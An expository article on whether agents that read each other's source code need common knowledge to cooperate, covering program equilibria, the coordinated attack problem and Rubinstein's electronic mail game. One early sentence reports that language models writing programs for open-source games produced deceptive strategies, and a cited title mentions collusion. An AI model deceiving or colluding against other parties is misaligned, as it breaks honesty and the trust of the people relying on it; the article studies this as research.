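# Must it be common knowledge that code is visible? Cooperation between source-reading agents and the electronic mail game

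## What does it mean for agents to read each other's code, and for this to be common knowledge?

Open-source game theory studies agents that can inspect each other's inner workings before they act. The agents are usually computer programs that each receive the other's source code as input, though Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, also count model weights, company bylaws and constitutions as code. The field's best-known result is that these programs can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where ordinary game theory predicts that both sides will defect. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this setting in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* by having language models write the programs, and saw both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerge.

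To get cooperation, the standard models assume that both programs' code is visible, that both programs read it correctly, and that this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose instead that programs A and B have each read the other's code, but neither can tell whether the other has done so. A sees that B cooperates with exact copies of itself, and A is one. But if A cooperates and its code never reached B, B may well defect. B has the same doubt about A. Is it enough for cooperation that both programs read the code successfully, or must each also know that the other succeeded, know that the other knows this about it, and so on to every depth? An old argument in economics and computer science suggests that no finite depth is enough in some coordination problems. The question is whether that argument carries over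 to programs that read code.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. The payoffs are below, with the row player's first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists write T for the payoff from defecting on a cooperator (here 3), R for mutual cooperation (2), P for mutual defection (0) and S for cooperating with a defector (−1). Any numbers with T > R > P > S make a Prisoner's Dilemma.

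Defection dominates, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator it yields 3 instead of 2, and against a defector 0 instead of −1. If the other player cooperates with probability q, the expected payoff is 3q − 1 from cooperating and 3q from defecting, so defecting is better by exactly 1 for every q. (It also lowers the other player's payoff by 3, which is why both end up worse off when both defect.) This holds even when q = 1, so a player who is certain that the other will cooperate still does better by defecting, however that certainty arose. In the plain game, then, knowledge about the other player, however deep, cannot make cooperation the better choice. Source code can help because it lets the other side's action depend on the code a player submits.

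*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) develops this idea with an example in which two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both gain if both open it, but each would most like to keep their own closed while the other's is open. They write their programs in an agreed language and give them to a single computer, which runs both. The approach draws on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file, so one program can open another and compare it with itself.

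This creates a second game, the program game. Each player submits a program, each program reads the other's source code and picks an action, and the players receive the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs for those actions. A program must pick a definite action whatever it reads, and Tennenholtz assigns a very bad payoff to any player whose program does not. Let U₁(p, q) be player 1's payoff when player 1 submits p and player 2 submits q. The pair (p, q) is a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different program, that is, if U₁(p′, q) ≤ U₁(p, q) for every program p′ player 1 could submit, and the same holds for player 2.

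*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) distinguishes designers, who play the upper game, from agents, who play the lower one. This distinction matters for any question about knowledge, because the information a designer has while writing a program can be quite different from the information the program has while running.

The simplest program that achieves cooperation cooperates if the code it reads is identical to its own and defects otherwise. This is the match program, which *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls CliqueBot. The idea predates Tennenholtz and the term "program equilibrium". The literature review in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) lists earlier versions by McAfee (1984), Howard (1988) and Rubinstein (1998). The program can be written as a quine, a program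 that reproduces its own source, so it doesn't need to contain a copy of itself that contains another copy, and so on. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) instead gives each program access to its own code, and the results are the same.

Suppose both players submit the match program, M. Each program reads the other, finds the same text as its own, and cooperates, so each player gets 2. Now suppose player 1 instead submits a program X whose text differs from M by at least a character. Player 2's program is still M, so it finds no match and defects. Player 1 then gets −1 if X cooperates, 0 if X defects, and something in between if X flips a coin. No deviation gets player 1 more than 0, which is less than 2, and the same is true for player 2, so (M, M) is a program equilibrium. Player 1 can't get the 3 for defecting on a cooperator, because that would take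 a program that defects while M cooperates with it, and M cooperates only with M.

It helps to see M next to the two programs that ignore their input.

| | M | Always defect | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **M** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |
| **Always defect** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |
| **Always cooperate** | −1, 3 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

In this small game, M does at least as well as constant defection in every column and better in one. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because no program can earn more than 0 against one that always defects. Tennenholtz proved more generally that program equilibria can support any payoffs the players can reach by randomising over their actions, as long as each player gets at least what the other cannot prevent it from getting (here, 0). So reading code makes cooperation possible, but other outcomes remain reasonable.

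The match program is also brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that two copies defect against each other if one has an added comment, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls the program "a poor citizen" for this reason. Programs that reason by proof about what the other will do can cooperate without having identical text.

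This brittleness gives the designers a coordination problem. Let M′ be M with a comment added. Two designers get 2 each if they both submit M or both submit M′, but 0 each if one submits M and the other M′. If they are choosing only between these two programs, neither is tempted to defect, and they just need to choose the same one. Theorists have thought common knowledge indispensable for this kind of problem.

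### Mutual knowledge and common knowledge

Economists and logicians usually define knowledge in terms of possibilities, which are all the ways the world might be. In each possibility, an agent has some information, which rules out some possibilities and leaves others open. The agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every possibility left open. The actual world is always left open, so nobody can know something false.

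The definition suits programs because it doesn't assume they have an inner life. A program's information is its input, plus its own code if it has access to it. The program knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation in which it would have received exactly that input. So a program doesn't know, in this sense, that its code has reached the other agent if it would receive the same text either way.

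The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) defines further layers recursively. A fact is mutual knowledge of order 1 if everyone knows it, of order 2 if everyone knows that everyone knows it, and of order n if everyone knows that it is mutual knowledge of order n − 1. Common knowledge is mutual knowledge of every finite order. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) lists these layers for two people: both know the fact, person 1 knows that person 2 knows it, person 2 knows that person 1 knows it, person 1 knows that person 2 knows that person 1 knows it, "and so on".

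The encyclopedia's example is a class whose instructor will be late. Suppose every student has already heard this in private. That is mutual knowledge of order 1, and each student may still think that she alone knows. If each student then receives a private note saying that all the others know, the class reaches order 2, but no student knows that anyone else received a note. Another round of private notes would bring the class to order 3 but not to order 4. If instead a student says out loud that the instructor will be late, the class reaches mutual knowledge of every order at once.

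Speaking aloud creates common knowledge, which no number of notes can do, because it is a public event, one that everyone knows of whenever it happens. Write E for such an event and K(E) for "everyone knows E". K(E) holds in every possibility where E holds, so anyone who knows E can infer K(E). If E has happened, everyone knows E, and hence everyone knows K(E), which is order 2. Everyone can repeat the inference to reach order 3 and every later order. E is therefore common knowledge whenever it happens, and so is anything that follows from E. Conversely, on the usual assumptions about knowledge, whatever is common knowledge follows from some public event. This gives a definition equivalent to the endless list, under which something is common knowledge if it follows from a public event that has happened.

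The public-event description also answers the worry that no finite mind could think infinitely many thoughts about thoughts. The philosopher David Lewis introduced the term "common knowledge" in *Convention* (1969). According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he held that the layers are a chain of logical consequences, which nobody has to reason through one by one. The students only have to hear the remark in a room where they can all see each other hearing it.

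### What the standard model takes everyone to know

An advance announcement that the programs will exchange code could be a public event. But the reading itself need not be, because it takes place inside one program and the other program may receive no input showing that it happened.

The standard model assumes that agents always succeed in reading each other's code. Critch and colleagues define the outcome of a game in one line of code, which runs each agent on the other's true source. Tennenholtz has a single computer holding both files. Neither model allows a program to receive a garbled text, or no text at all. If a fact holds in every possibility a model allows, every agent knows it, knows that every other agent knows it, and so on. Common knowledge of successful reading therefore follows from how the models are set up, without a separate argument.

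Several different things can be common knowledge, and they are easy to confuse. Geanakoplos (1992), in *Common Knowledge*, treats common knowledge of events, of actions and of rationality as separate hypotheses about economic behaviour, and we need to make similar distinctions for programs.

The first candidate for common knowledge is the rules of the game: what the payoffs are, which programs the players may submit, and that each program will see the other's code. Duclaux and colleagues state that the set of admissible programs is common knowledge between the players, though they later call full transparency a strong assumption and relax it. Most models of strategic reasoning also treat the rules as common knowledge, usually without comment. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, point out that the structure of the game remains background knowledge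 for everybody even in their own model, which they built to vary what agents know about each other's strategies.

Whether each reading succeeds is a separate fact about a particular encounter. Two programs can have common knowledge of the rules, including the rule that each will see the other's code, and still be unsure whether the right file arrived this time.

Agents might also know what each program will do, but this takes more than knowing its code. The code is a rule that turns inputs into actions, so predicting the action requires knowing the input too. Program A in the opening example knows B's rule, which is to cooperate on reading this text and defect on reading any other. A does not know which B will do, because A does not know what B has read. Even when the input is known, the action can be hard to work out. Critch and colleagues devote most of their paper to pairs of short, fully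 specified programs whose behaviour towards each other surprises people who can read both texts.

The argument for (M, M) used surprisingly little of this. It needed both readings to succeed, but neither program had to know that the other's reading had succeeded, since M just compares two texts and acts on the result. That may only reflect how crude M is. M doesn't estimate the chance of cooperating alone, and a program that did would presumably need to know more. The players who submit the programs need some information too, because each has reason to submit M only if the other is likely enough to submit the same text.

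The three kinds of knowledge can also fail separately. When one company can only query another's model as a black box, the rule that codes are visible does not hold, and the two companies may not agree on how much each can see. Two programs may be certain of the rules but uncertain whether a file arrived. Both files may also arrive intact while neither program can work out what the other's code will do. A failure of one kind may do more damage than a failure of another, so later sections cover them separately.

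## Why can no number of confirmations guarantee a joint attack?

Computer networking has long dealt with doubt about whether a file arrived, because links between machines often lose messages. E. A. Akkoyunlu, K. Ekanadham and R. V. Huber described the difficulty in 1975, using two groups of gangsters who have to act together. Jim Gray retold it with generals in 1978, and it is now usually known as the coordinated attack problem. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026), it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

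*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives the standard version of the story. Two divisions of an army are camped on two hills, and the enemy is in the valley between them. If both divisions attack together they win, but if only one attacks it loses. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who needs an hour to cross the valley and may get lost or be captured. On this night the messenger happens to get through every time. How long do the generals need to arrange the attack?

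No number of confirmations can guarantee a joint attack, because the general who sent the last message can't tell whether it arrived. Suppose General A sends the message "attack at dawn" and B receives it. A doesn't know that B has it, and B would stay put without it, so A won't attack until B confirms. B's confirmation arrives, but B doesn't know that it did, and B knows that A is waiting for it, so now B needs a confirmation of the confirmation. Each message that arrives adds one layer of knowledge: first B knows of the order, then A knows that B knows, then B knows that A knows that B knows.

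### Removing the last messenger

Perhaps a cleverer scheme than back-and-forth confirmation would work. To rule this out, we need an argument that covers every scheme. Call a protocol any rule that tells each general what to send and whether to attack, given the messages that general has sent and received so far and the time on the general's clock. For now, the rule involves no coin flips. It has to meet two requirements: no general ever attacks alone, and neither attacks if no message gets through at all. (Without the second requirement the generals could just attack every dawn, and they wouldn't need messengers.)

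Suppose some protocol meets both requirements and on some night leads to an attack after n messages have arrived, the last of them from A to B. On a second night, everything is the same until the moment of that last arrival, but that messenger and every later one are lost. A receives nothing after that moment on either night, so A has the same information on both nights and attacks on both. Since no general ever attacks alone, B must attack on the second night too, so the protocol also leads to an attack after only n − 1 arrivals.

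By the same step, an attack after n − 1 arrivals implies an attack after n − 2, and so on down to an attack after none, which the second requirement forbids. So no protocol that meets both requirements ever leads to an attack, even when every messenger gets through.

No number of confirmations is enough even if the generals trust each other completely. Halpern's *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* treats them as a team with identical interests, playing against an environment that controls the messengers. Each general likes a joint attack best, then no attack, then a lone attack by either general. Neither gains by staying home while the other attacks, whereas a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains by defecting on a cooperator. The generals are more like the two designers choosing between M and M′, who only needed to make the same choice.

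### Why the attack must be common knowledge

Yemini and Cohen proved the impossibility in 1979. According to *Common knowledge revisited*, Halpern and Moses later gave a different, two-part proof based on what the generals know.

The first part is that a joint attack is common knowledge whenever it happens, under any protocol that never lets a general attack alone. Suppose both generals are attacking. In every situation that A can't tell apart from this one, A attacks because A has the same information, and B attacks because the protocol never lets A attack alone. So A knows that both are attacking, and by the same reasoning so does B. A joint attack is therefore a public event, which makes it common knowledge whenever it happens.

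The second part is that unreliable messages never create common knowledge. Halpern and Moses call communication "not guaranteed" if messages may stop arriving at any point and an agent who hears nothing can't rule out that its own messages are failing too. In such a system, a fact is common knowledge at a given time only if it would have been common knowledge then had no message arrived.

The proof removes messages one at a time, as before. The sender of the last message to arrive would have the same information if that message had been lost. When something is common knowledge, everyone involved knows that it is, so if the sender can't tell two situations apart, the same things are common knowledge in both. Losing the last message therefore doesn't change what is common knowledge, and the same argument applies to the message before it.

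Some facts can still become common knowledge without any messages. If everyone can see the same clock, at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. But there is no joint attack on a night without messages, so a joint attack isn't common knowledge on that night. The second part then implies that a joint attack isn't common knowledge on any other night either, and the first part implies that it never happens. The result also holds if every message is sure to arrive eventually, as long as there is no limit on how late it can be.

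Agents don't always need common knowledge to do something together. Halpern and Moses contrast the generals with a well-known puzzle about children who have been playing in the mud. Each child can see every forehead but their own. Their father announces that at least one forehead is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that their own is. Suppose that only Alice and Bob are muddy. Both already knew what the father announced, since each could see the other. But Alice didn't know that Bob knew it, because if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud. After the announcement she does know this, so when Bob can't prove that he is muddy the first time the father asks, she works out that she must be muddy too, and says so the second time.

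With k muddy children, mutual knowledge of order k is enough for them to work out that they are muddy, but order k − 1 is not. The generals can reach any finite order if enough messengers get through, but no finite order is enough to guarantee a joint attack.

### A guarantee is more than a high probability

The generals' task is so hard because they want to be certain. Halpern and Moses point out that if we know something about how likely messages are to arrive, a protocol can make it very likely that when one general attacks, the other does too. For example, A could send ten messengers and attack regardless, while B attacks if at least one of them arrives. If the enemy catches each messenger with probability 1/2, independently of the others, A attacks alone with probability 1/1024. Most real generals would probably accept that risk. But no protocol that leads to an attack can guarantee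 even the weaker condition that if one general attacks, the other will attack eventually.

The figure of 1/1024 holds only if messages are lost independently. Halpern explains that computer scientists usually leave probabilities out of this problem because they are so difficult to estimate. Real messages often fail because a network is congested, and congestion that stops one message may well stop the next nine. A more cautious approach is to let an adversary choose which messages get lost. The ten-messenger scheme then fails, because the adversary stops all ten and A is certain to attack alone.

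### Choosing the required depth at random

George Varghese and Nancy Lynch found a randomized protocol that does much better against an adversary. The generals communicate for a fixed number of rounds, R, and in each round they send each other everything they know. The adversary decides which generals start out willing to attack and which messages get lost, but can't see the generals' random choices.

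If either general is unwilling, neither may attack. If both are willing and every message arrives, both must attack. In all other cases, each general may attack or not, but the probability that exactly one attacks must stay below some limit, whatever the adversary does.

Before the first round, A draws a secret key k uniformly at random from the integers 1 to R. A includes the key in every message to B, so it is secret only from the adversary. Each general tracks an "information level", which starts at 0 and rises to 1 when the general first hears from the other. After that, a general reaches level n + 1 on learning that the other has reached level n. At the end, a general attacks if both are willing and its own level is at least k.

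The two levels never differ by more than 1, because a general at level n has learned that the other reached at least n − 1. If the levels are equal, the generals do the same thing. If they are n and n − 1, the generals act differently only when k = n. The adversary fixes the levels by choosing which messages to lose, but must do so without knowing k, so the probability that k = n is 1/R.

With R = 10 and both generals willing, the adversary has options like these:

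| Messages that arrive | A's level | B's level | Both attack | One attacks alone | Neither attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| All in rounds 1–5, then only B's in round 6 | 6 | 5 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| All except A's in round 10 | 10 | 9 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| All | 10 | 10 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, both generals attack if k is 5 or less, neither attacks if k is 7 or more, and A attacks alone if k is 6. The third row shows that an adversary can create the full 10% risk by stopping just one message out of twenty. Stopping more messages makes a joint attack less likely but never raises the chance of a lone attack above 10%. This limit holds only if the key stays secret, because an adversary who knew that k was 6 could choose the second row and make A attack alone every time.

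Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved in June 2026 that the levels are exactly layers of knowledge about which generals are willing. A general at level 1 knows who is willing, a general at level 2 knows that both know this, and a general has reached level n if and only if that general knows that this fact is mutual knowledge of order n − 1. The protocol therefore amounts to picking a depth at random and attacking if your knowledge goes at least that deep. Any fixed depth would fail, because the adversary could stop the messages when one general has reached it and the other hasn't.

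Varghese and Lynch's protocol achieves a 1/R risk of disagreement, but they had shown only that no protocol can get the risk below 1/(R + 1). Lehnherr and Rajsbaum also raised this lower bound to 1/R. For R = 10, the lowest possible risk is therefore 10%, whereas the older bound allowed for a risk as low as about 9.1%.

The proof is short enough to give in outline. Let e be the highest probability of disagreement that the adversary can bring about under some protocol. We need two facts:

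- For any given pattern of losses, the two generals' probabilities of attacking differ by at most e, since whenever only one of them attacks, they disagree.
- If a general receives the same messages under two patterns, that general attacks with the same probability under both.

If both generals are willing but no messages arrive, each attacks with probability 0, because a general who has heard nothing must allow for the other being unwilling. If only A's first message gets through, A has still received nothing, so A's probability is still 0 and B's can be at most e. If B's first message then reaches A as well, B has received nothing new, so B's probability is still at most e. The same argument with the generals swapped gives the same limit for A.

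Each further round of delivered messages raises the limit by at most e, so after R full rounds each general attacks with probability at most R × e. But when every message arrives, both must attack with certainty. So R × e must be at least 1, which means e must be at least 1/R.

Against this adversary, the generals need 100 rounds to reduce the risk of a lone attack to 1%, whereas seven messengers would be enough if each independently had an even chance of getting through. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum also consider a weaker adversary, who must let at least one message through in every round. The lower bound on the risk then shrinks in proportion to 1/3ᴿ, so much smaller risks may be possible, but the bound never reaches zero.

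### When the message is sure to arrive but nobody knows when

Halpern and Moses found that common knowledge can fail even when every message is sure to arrive. In their example, processor R2 sends a message to processor D2. Both know that it arrives either immediately or after a fixed delay, say one second. The message has no timestamp.

One second after sending the message, R2 knows that D2 has it. D2 can't tell whether the message took a second or no time to arrive, so D2 has to wait a full second after receiving it to be sure that R2 knows D2 has it. Because the message may have taken a second to arrive, R2 has to wait until two seconds after sending it to know that D2's second is up. Every further layer of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes one more second. After an hour there are 3,600 such layers, but it never becomes common knowledge that R2 sent the message.

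The delay alone doesn't prevent common knowledge. If the message always took exactly one second, it would be common knowledge after one second that R2 had sent it. The same would be true if both processors could see one accurate clock and R2 wrote the sending time in the message. But common knowledge has to begin for everyone at the same instant, because once it holds, everyone involved knows that it does. If nobody can be sure of such an instant, nothing new can become common knowledge.

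Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, neither practical computer networks nor people can create new common knowledge. Even the student who told the whole class that the instructor would be late did not strictly create it, because her classmates may have taken in the remark at slightly different moments.

Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, argue that the usual definition of common knowledge is at fault. Under that definition, they point out, varying internet delays prevent any new idea raised in a video meeting from being common knowledge when the meeting ends, though everyone can sensibly act as if it were. They propose tying each agent's knowledge to an event instead of a clock time. The content of a message can then be common knowledge between A when she sends it and B when he receives it, even if that is hours later. This holds if A knows when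 she sends the message that B will know when he receives it that A knew the content when she sent it, and so on.

In one example, two generals want to attack at sundown if conditions are good. Each needs at least an hour to prepare, and neither wants to prepare for nothing. Around noon one of them learns that conditions are good and sends an emissary, who is sure to reach the other camp but may take from one to two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock. On the usual definition, they don't have common knowledge of the good conditions until sundown, when it is too late to prepare, but on the new definition they have it in time. The first general can start preparing when he sends the emissary and the second when the emissary arrives, and neither has a reason to do anything else.

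Programs that read each other's code therefore don't need to coordinate their timing, at least when the files are sure to arrive. The payoffs of a program game depend on what both programs do, not on whether they act simultaneously, so each program can act once it has read the other.

Gonczarowski and Moses prove that sending and receiving a message always give common knowledge of its content, in their sense, if and only if in every possible course of events either both happen or neither does. This condition fails if the messenger might never arrive, however likely he is to get through. For the same reason, they say, their definition does not restore cooperation in the electronic mail game, Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 version of the problem, in which the players have payoffs and each message has a small, known chance of getting lost.

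## How does the electronic mail game unravel?

The generals in the coordinated attack problem fail because they won't accept any risk of attacking alone. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, studied players who will take a risk if the odds are good enough. They know how likely each message is to get lost and choose whatever gives them the highest expected payoff. Rubinstein proved that no number of confirmations is enough for such players, even if messages almost never get lost.

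### Two states and a count on each screen

Players 1 and 2 each choose between a safe action, A, and a risky action, B. The action they want to coordinate on depends on whether the world is in state a or state b. In de Jaegher's *Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game* (2007), they want to watch a good film together, which is either on television (state a) or at the cinema (state b). Each player can stay at home (A) or go out (B). The payoffs are below, with player 1's first.

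| State a | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 2, 2 | 0, −3 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | −3, 0 | 0, 0 |

| State b | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 0, 0 | 0, −3 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | −3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In state b, each player gains 2 if both play B (the joint gain, M), and a player who plays B alone loses 3 (the lone loss, L). M here is a number, not the match program. The game requires L to be greater than M. As with the generals, nobody gains by leaving the other to act alone, so the only reason to play A in state b is the fear of playing B alone.

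State b has a prior probability π of less than one half, here 0.4. Only player 1 learns the state. In state b, player 1's computer automatically sends a message to player 2's computer. Player 2's computer automatically confirms it, player 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message independently gets lost with probability ε, here 0.1, and the exchange stops at the first loss. In state a, neither computer sends anything.

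When the exchange is over, each player's screen shows how many messages that player's own computer has sent. The players then choose their actions. All these rules are common knowledge, including the values of π and ε. The possible pairs of counts form a single sequence, which begins like this:

| Player 1's count | Player 2's count | State | Probability | Order of mutual knowledge that the state is b |
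|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | a | 0.6 | none |
| 1 | 0 | b | 0.04 | none (only player 1 knows) |
| 1 | 1 | b | 0.036 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | b | 0.0324 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | b | 0.0292 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | b | 0.0262 | 4 |

Each message that arrives moves the players down one row. In state b, the computers send ten messages on average before the exchange stops. If ε were 0.001, they would send a thousand.

Each player sees only their own count, so nearly every count leaves two neighbouring rows possible. If player 1's count is 1, player 2's may be 0 or 1. If player 2's count is 1, player 1's may be 1 or 2. The one exception is a count of 0 for player 1, which occurs only in state a and leaves just one row possible.

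### What a player learns from silence

Suppose a player's computer has sent a message and no reply has come. Either the message got lost, which has probability ε, or it arrived and the reply got lost, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. The probability that the message itself got lost is therefore

z = ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1 / (2 − ε).

The probability z is always more than one half. It is about 0.526 when ε is 0.1 and about 0.5025 when ε is 0.01. Making the messages more reliable brings z closer to one half but never below it. The exchange gets longer, but it still ends with a lost message, and each player still can't tell whether their own last message or the reply to it was lost. Their own message is slightly more likely to be the lost one, because the reply could get lost only if that message had arrived.

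So although each message has a 90% chance of arriving, a player who has received no reply to their last message gives it only a 47% chance of having arrived. In the table, a player with a count of at least 1 could be in either of two rows, and gives probability z to the upper one, where the other player's count is the lower of its two possible values.

### The induction

If player 1 plays A in state a, where A is the better action for both players to coordinate on, we can work out what each player does at each count, starting from 0.

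If player 2's count is 0, either the state is a, or the state is b and the first message got lost. The probability of state a is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.04) = 0.9375. Playing A yields 2 in state a and 0 in state b, for an expected payoff of 1.875. Playing B yields −3 in state a and at most 2 in state b, for an expected payoff of at most about −2.69, so player 2 plays A.

Now suppose that player 1's count is 1. Player 1 knows that the state is b, but gives probability 0.526 to player 2's count being 0, and player 2 plays A at that count. Even if player 2 is certain to play B at count 1, player 1's expected payoff from B is only

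−3 × 0.526 + 2 × 0.474 ≈ −0.63.

A is worth 0, so player 1 also plays A. Player 2 at count 1 then faces the same choice. With probability 0.526, player 1's count is also 1 and player 1 therefore plays A, so B is again worth at most about −0.63 to player 2.

Every later step works the same way. Suppose a player has a count of at least 1, and we have already shown that the other player plays A at the lower of the two counts they might have. Then B is worth at most −Lz + M(1 − z), which is negative because L is greater than M and z is greater than one half (z > M/(M + L) is enough). A is worth 0, so the player chooses A. The argument goes from player 1 at count 1 to player 2 at count 1, then to player 1 at count 2, and so on through every count.

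At count 17, player 1 is certain that the state is b, that player 2 knows it, and that player 2 knows that player 1 knows it. Player 1 is unsure only whether player 2's count is 16 or 17. That matters only because player 2 would play A at 16, for fear that player 1's count is also 16. The chain of fears goes down to player 2 at count 0, who has a good reason to play A because the state is probably a. At high counts, the players no longer doubt the state itself, only what the other knows or believes. Game theorists call this kind of doubt higher-order uncertainty.

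The argument doesn't depend much on the numbers. Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022), in *Rubinstein's Proof*, set the prior probability of state b at 0.49 and the loss from playing B alone at 4. The expected payoff of B is then below −1 at every count of 1 or more.

The game unravels even if state b is much more likely than state a. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, show this for a version with generals, in which state a means that the enemy is prepared. The generals never attack, however unlikely it is that the enemy is prepared, as long as messages get lost even more rarely. In the film game, suppose state b has probability 0.99 and one message in a thousand gets lost. If player 2 receives nothing, the probability of state a is still 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.00099), or about 91%. The induction starts as before, so the 1% chance of state a makes the players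 forgo the joint gain 99% of the time.

### What exactly the result says

A strategy is a rule that picks an action for every count. As with programs, a pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player gains by switching. Rubinstein shows that player 1 plays A in state a in only one equilibrium, and that in this equilibrium both players play A at every count. The players therefore get 2 in state a and 0 in state b, for an average of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If the state were common knowledge, they could play A in state a and B in state b and get 2 every time. They would also get 1.2 without any email, so the confirmations do not raise their average payoff.

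The proposition needs its condition about player 1 because there is also an equilibrium in which both players always play B, as Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2015) point out in *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game*. In state a, player 1 knows that both would do better with A, but if player 2 plays B, player 1 gets 0 from either action and has no reason to switch. This equilibrium is worth only 0.8 to each player, and it depends on those two payoffs being exactly equal. If both players lost even a little by playing B together in state a, player 1 would always play A there, and the only equilibrium would be for both players always to play A.

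Rubinstein concluded that players with a large but finite number of layers of knowledge can be in a very different position from players with common knowledge. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, notes that how surprising this is depends on whether a high message count seems close to common knowledge. For every positive ε, the players face the whole sequence of counts, and each player is unsure between neighbouring counts. When ε is exactly 0, the only possibilities are no messages and endless messages. So a tiny ε may not be a small departure from ε = 0.

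### A limit on the number of messages

Two changes to the game make coordination possible again. According to Grafenhofer and Kuhle, Rubinstein discussed one of them, a known limit on the number of messages.

The simplest limit is one message, which player 1's computer sends to player 2's computer in state b, with no confirmation. Morris and Shin show that the players can then coordinate. If player 2 plays B when the message arrives and A when it doesn't, player 1 expects player 2 to play B with probability 0.9. Playing B therefore gives player 1 an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, compared with 0 for A. When the message arrives, player 2 knows that the state is b and that player 1 is playing B, so player 2 also does best by playing B. In general, this works if ε is below M/(M + L), which is 0.4 here.

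Player 1 has no more evidence that the message arrived than at count 1 in the original game. But player 1 wasn't expecting a reply, so the lack of one doesn't lower the probability of arrival, which stays at 0.9 instead of falling to 0.474. Confirmations are meant to reassure the players, but they also give a player who receives no reply a reason to doubt that the message arrived.

With a limit of two messages, player 1 expects a confirmation and plays A without it, by the same calculation as before. Player 2 doesn't expect anything after sending the confirmation, so player 2 gives it a 90% chance of arriving and plays B. More generally, de Jaegher shows that when there is a last possible message, the players can coordinate by each playing B only if they have received every message that they could have received. The induction still rules out B at lower counts, but it breaks down for whoever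 sends the last message. With ε = 0.1, this gives the following results in state b:

| Most messages allowed | Both play B | One plays B alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 9% |
| 3 | 73% | 8% |
| 10 | 35% | 4% |
| 20 | 12% | 1% |
| No limit | 0% | 0% |

Each extra confirmation makes joint action less likely, because one more message has to arrive. De Jaegher (2015), in *Beneficial Long Communication in the Multi-Player Electronic Mail Game*, notes that this is specific to two players and that extra confirmations can help when there are more. Even with two players, limiting the number of confirmations doesn't guarantee coordination. If each player expects the other to play A regardless of the messages, neither will play B.

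The players in Rubinstein's game can't set such a limit, because their computers send confirmations automatically. De Jaegher's 2007 paper describes a version by Binmore and Samuelson (2001) in which players decide whether to send messages and whether to pay attention to them, and doing either lowers their payoff. The players can then settle on a single message or a single confirmation. They can also get stuck with a wasteful convention in which each insists on many confirmations because each expects the other to insist. De Jaegher finds that once players can send a "confirmation" of a message they never received, these conventions no longer pass the standard tests of whether an equilibrium is credible.

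Grafenhofer and Kuhle keep the automatic, unlimited exchange but give each player evidence besides silence about the other's count. For instance, a general might see from a distance that somebody has entered the other camp. In their model, each player gets a reading of the other's count that is usually right but sometimes one too high. If the reading is accurate enough, there are equilibria in which the players switch to B once the counts are high enough. Always playing A remains an equilibrium.

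### Making both players pay

The other change is to the payoffs, so that both players lose 3 whenever only one of them plays B. Everything else stays the same, including the endless confirmations. One possible plan is for player 1 to play B whenever the state is b, and for player 2 to play B whenever at least one message has arrived.

The hard case is again player 1 at count 1. The expected payoff of B is still about −0.63, for the same reason as before. But A is no longer safe, because if player 2's count is 1, player 2 will play B and player 1 will lose 3 by playing A. This has probability 0.474, so the expected payoff of A is about −1.42, and player 1 does better by playing B. At all higher counts, player 1 knows that player 2 will play B. Player 2 has no reason to depart from the plan either, so the plan is an equilibrium.

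For general M and L, player 1 prefers B at count 1 if −Lz + M(1 − z) is greater than −L(1 − z). Substituting z = 1/(2 − ε) gives ε < M/(M + L), the same condition as for a single message. Morris and Shin prove more generally that when losses are shared, any system of messages has an equilibrium in which the players almost always coordinate on the risky action, provided that the state that calls for it is likely enough. Always playing A is still an equilibrium, though, as it is when the number of messages is limited.

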